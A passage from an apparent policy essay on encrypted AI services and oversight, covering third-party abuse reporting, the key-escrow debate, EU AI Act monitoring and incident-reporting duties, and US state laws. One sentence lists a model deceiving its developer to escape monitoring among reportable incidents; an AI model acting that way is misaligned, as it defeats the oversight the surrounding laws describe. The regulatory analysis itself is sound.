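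Someone other than the developer can judge reports. *Third-Party Moderation of Abuse Reports* (Gregoire, Schell and Eskandarian, 2026) notes that franking in WhatsApp and Messenger assumes the platform is also the moderator, while other designs separate the two roles. *Abuse Reporting and Enforcement for Third-Party Moderators in Private Messaging* (Gregoire, Keegan and Eskandarian, 2026) also covers enforcement when an outside moderator judges the reports. An independent body could use similar methods to receive complaints about an AI model without holding anyone's key.

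Voluntary reports also preserve more privacy than automatic flags. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega et al., 2024) explains that end-to-end encryption, strictly defined, must prevent outsiders from learning even whether a message contains a given word. An automatic one-bit flag to the developer would break that rule. Users can still choose to report an exchange, since encryption has never stopped recipients from sharing what they receive.

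### The dispute over key escrow

A government or independent body could keep copies of all clients' keys and use them only with a warrant or after a serious alert. Cryptographers and governments have argued about this arrangement, called key escrow, since the 1990s. In 2015, after American and British officials called for guaranteed access to encrypted messages, Harold Abelson and fourteen other security specialists argued against key escrow in *Keys Under Doormats*.

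They argued that escrow would reverse good practice. Modern messaging apps delete keys soon after using them so that someone who steals a key cannot read old messages, but escrow would require someone to keep those keys. Escrow would also make systems more complicated and therefore more prone to flaws, and anyone who broke into the store of keys could read everything. They added that no one had explained which governments would get access to a service used worldwide.

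The danger of a central store applies directly to encrypted AI. The point about deleting keys is weaker here, because FHE evaluation keys are large, which already discourages users from changing keys often.

Some later proposals tried to avoid escrow. In 2018 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, suggested that a messaging company could secretly add an official to a suspect's conversation, which would leave the encryption intact. Critics replied that the company would have to deceive its users about who was in the conversation, and that people would have less reason to trust its software. In 2019 a working group convened by the Carnegie Endowment concluded that the debate was more likely to make progress on data stored on seized phones than on messages in transit.

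Others proposed scanning messages on the user's device before encryption. Many of the 2015 group opposed this too, in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), partly because a government could later expand the scan to other content without users being able to tell. The same objection applies to an AI service that makes clients run a safety classifier on their own devices, unless outsiders can inspect the classifier and every update to it.

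How much these arguments count against an AI monitor depends on the alternative. Adding escrow to a service whose clients hold the only keys would make those clients less safe. But the developers of the strongest models can already read most of what people send them. An independent body that could open exchanges only with the consent of three of five holders would give those people more privacy than they have now, even with all the risks that the 2015 group described.

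### Monitoring duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides the monitoring of high-risk systems between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, an organisation that uses it. In the hospital example, the developer is the provider and each hospital is a deployer.

*Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. They must tell the provider immediately about a serious incident, suspend use if they have reason to think the system poses certain risks, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

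Providers have a broader duty under *Article 72* (European Commission edition) to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. The data may come from deployers or other sources. *Article 73* (as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of them, or within ten days if someone has died. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers must then investigate and correct the problem.

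The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed some of these rules in July 2026. Article 26 will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, and to high-risk systems in products that already have EU safety rules from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review lists medical devices among these products. The regulation sets no new date for Articles 72 and 73, which formally took effect on 2 August 2026. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems were postponed, so the two articles will probably have little practical effect before the later dates. Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly.

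A provider without the key could probably comply with Article 72 for a hospital model. The article doesn't require the provider to read individual predictions, and the provider could make the monthly report part of the instructions that hospitals must follow. Waiting for complaints would probably not be enough, because the provider has to collect data actively. Hospitals would also need to keep their old secret keys for as long as they keep encrypted logs, because nobody can read the logs to investigate an incident without them.

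The amended Act may help with checks for bias, because its new Article 4a lets deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, including health data, when strictly necessary to find and correct discrimination. The data must not pass to anyone else. A hospital could therefore compare the model's errors across ethnic groups itself and send the developer only totals that don't identify anyone.

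Incident reporting is less certain to work. The deadline in Article 73 runs from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of an incident, and a provider that sees only ciphertexts may never become aware of one. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) proposes giving deployers 24 hours to inform the provider. Under the proposal, a deployer that gets no answer within another 24 hours takes over the provider's reporting duties. This helps when a hospital recognises an incident, but not when each hospital sees five misses and attributes them to chance.

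The gap is wider for medical devices. Article 73 limits reports about them to breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination, because device law has its own system for reporting injuries. The Commission proposes that such breaches be reportable only if they interfere significantly with people's rights on a large scale. A single hospital cannot tell whether a fault is large-scale, and the developer can tell only if the hospitals send it their counts.

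The Act depends even more on reports from others when no organisation holds the key. Someone who uses AI for personal purposes is not a deployer under the Act, so they have no duty to monitor it. Most chatbots are not high-risk systems, but providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also track and report serious incidents. If only individual users could read the exchanges, these providers would have to rely on complaints, the press and the police to learn of such incidents.

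The amended Act also bans AI systems that foreseeably generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if they lack adequate safeguards. Since 2 December 2026, those safeguards have had to prevent such images reliably and correct misuse that someone observes or reports. An encrypted guardrail might prevent the images reliably if it were accurate enough. But a provider without the key could act only on reported misuse, because it could not observe any itself.

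Regulators can face the same obstacle. When a provider builds a system on its own general-purpose model, the EU's AI Office usually supervises the system and can order the provider to give access to it and keep data. If the provider has only ciphertexts, the AI Office needs the keyholder's help to read them. But the office's exclusive powers cover a deployer only if the deployer is the provider or part of the same company, so a national authority might have to approach an outside keyholder.

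Police forces are the clearest exception, because neither Article 26 nor Article 72 requires them to share sensitive operational data with the provider. Under the Act, a provider may therefore already be unable to see how its system performs for the police, in work where mistakes can deprive people of their freedom.

### Reporting duties in US states

California has the closest American equivalent to Article 73. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must alert an authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour limit and takes effect on 1 January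 2027.

Neither law would cover the heart-disease model. California's law applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and training Llama 3.1 8B, the model behind Bel-0, took less than a hundredth of that. The incidents it covers include catastrophic accidents and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. If encryption became fast enough for larger models, a developer without the key could meet the deadlines but would discover few incidents to report. California also lets members of the public report incidents, so a keyholder could report them directly to the state.

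Colorado legislators passed a rule in 2024 that would have suited the hospitals better. It would have required a developer to warn the attorney general and all its known deployers within 90 days of discovering that a high-risk system had probably caused discrimination, or of receiving a credible report of this from a deployer. One hospital's report could therefore have led the developer to warn the other nine. They postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect.
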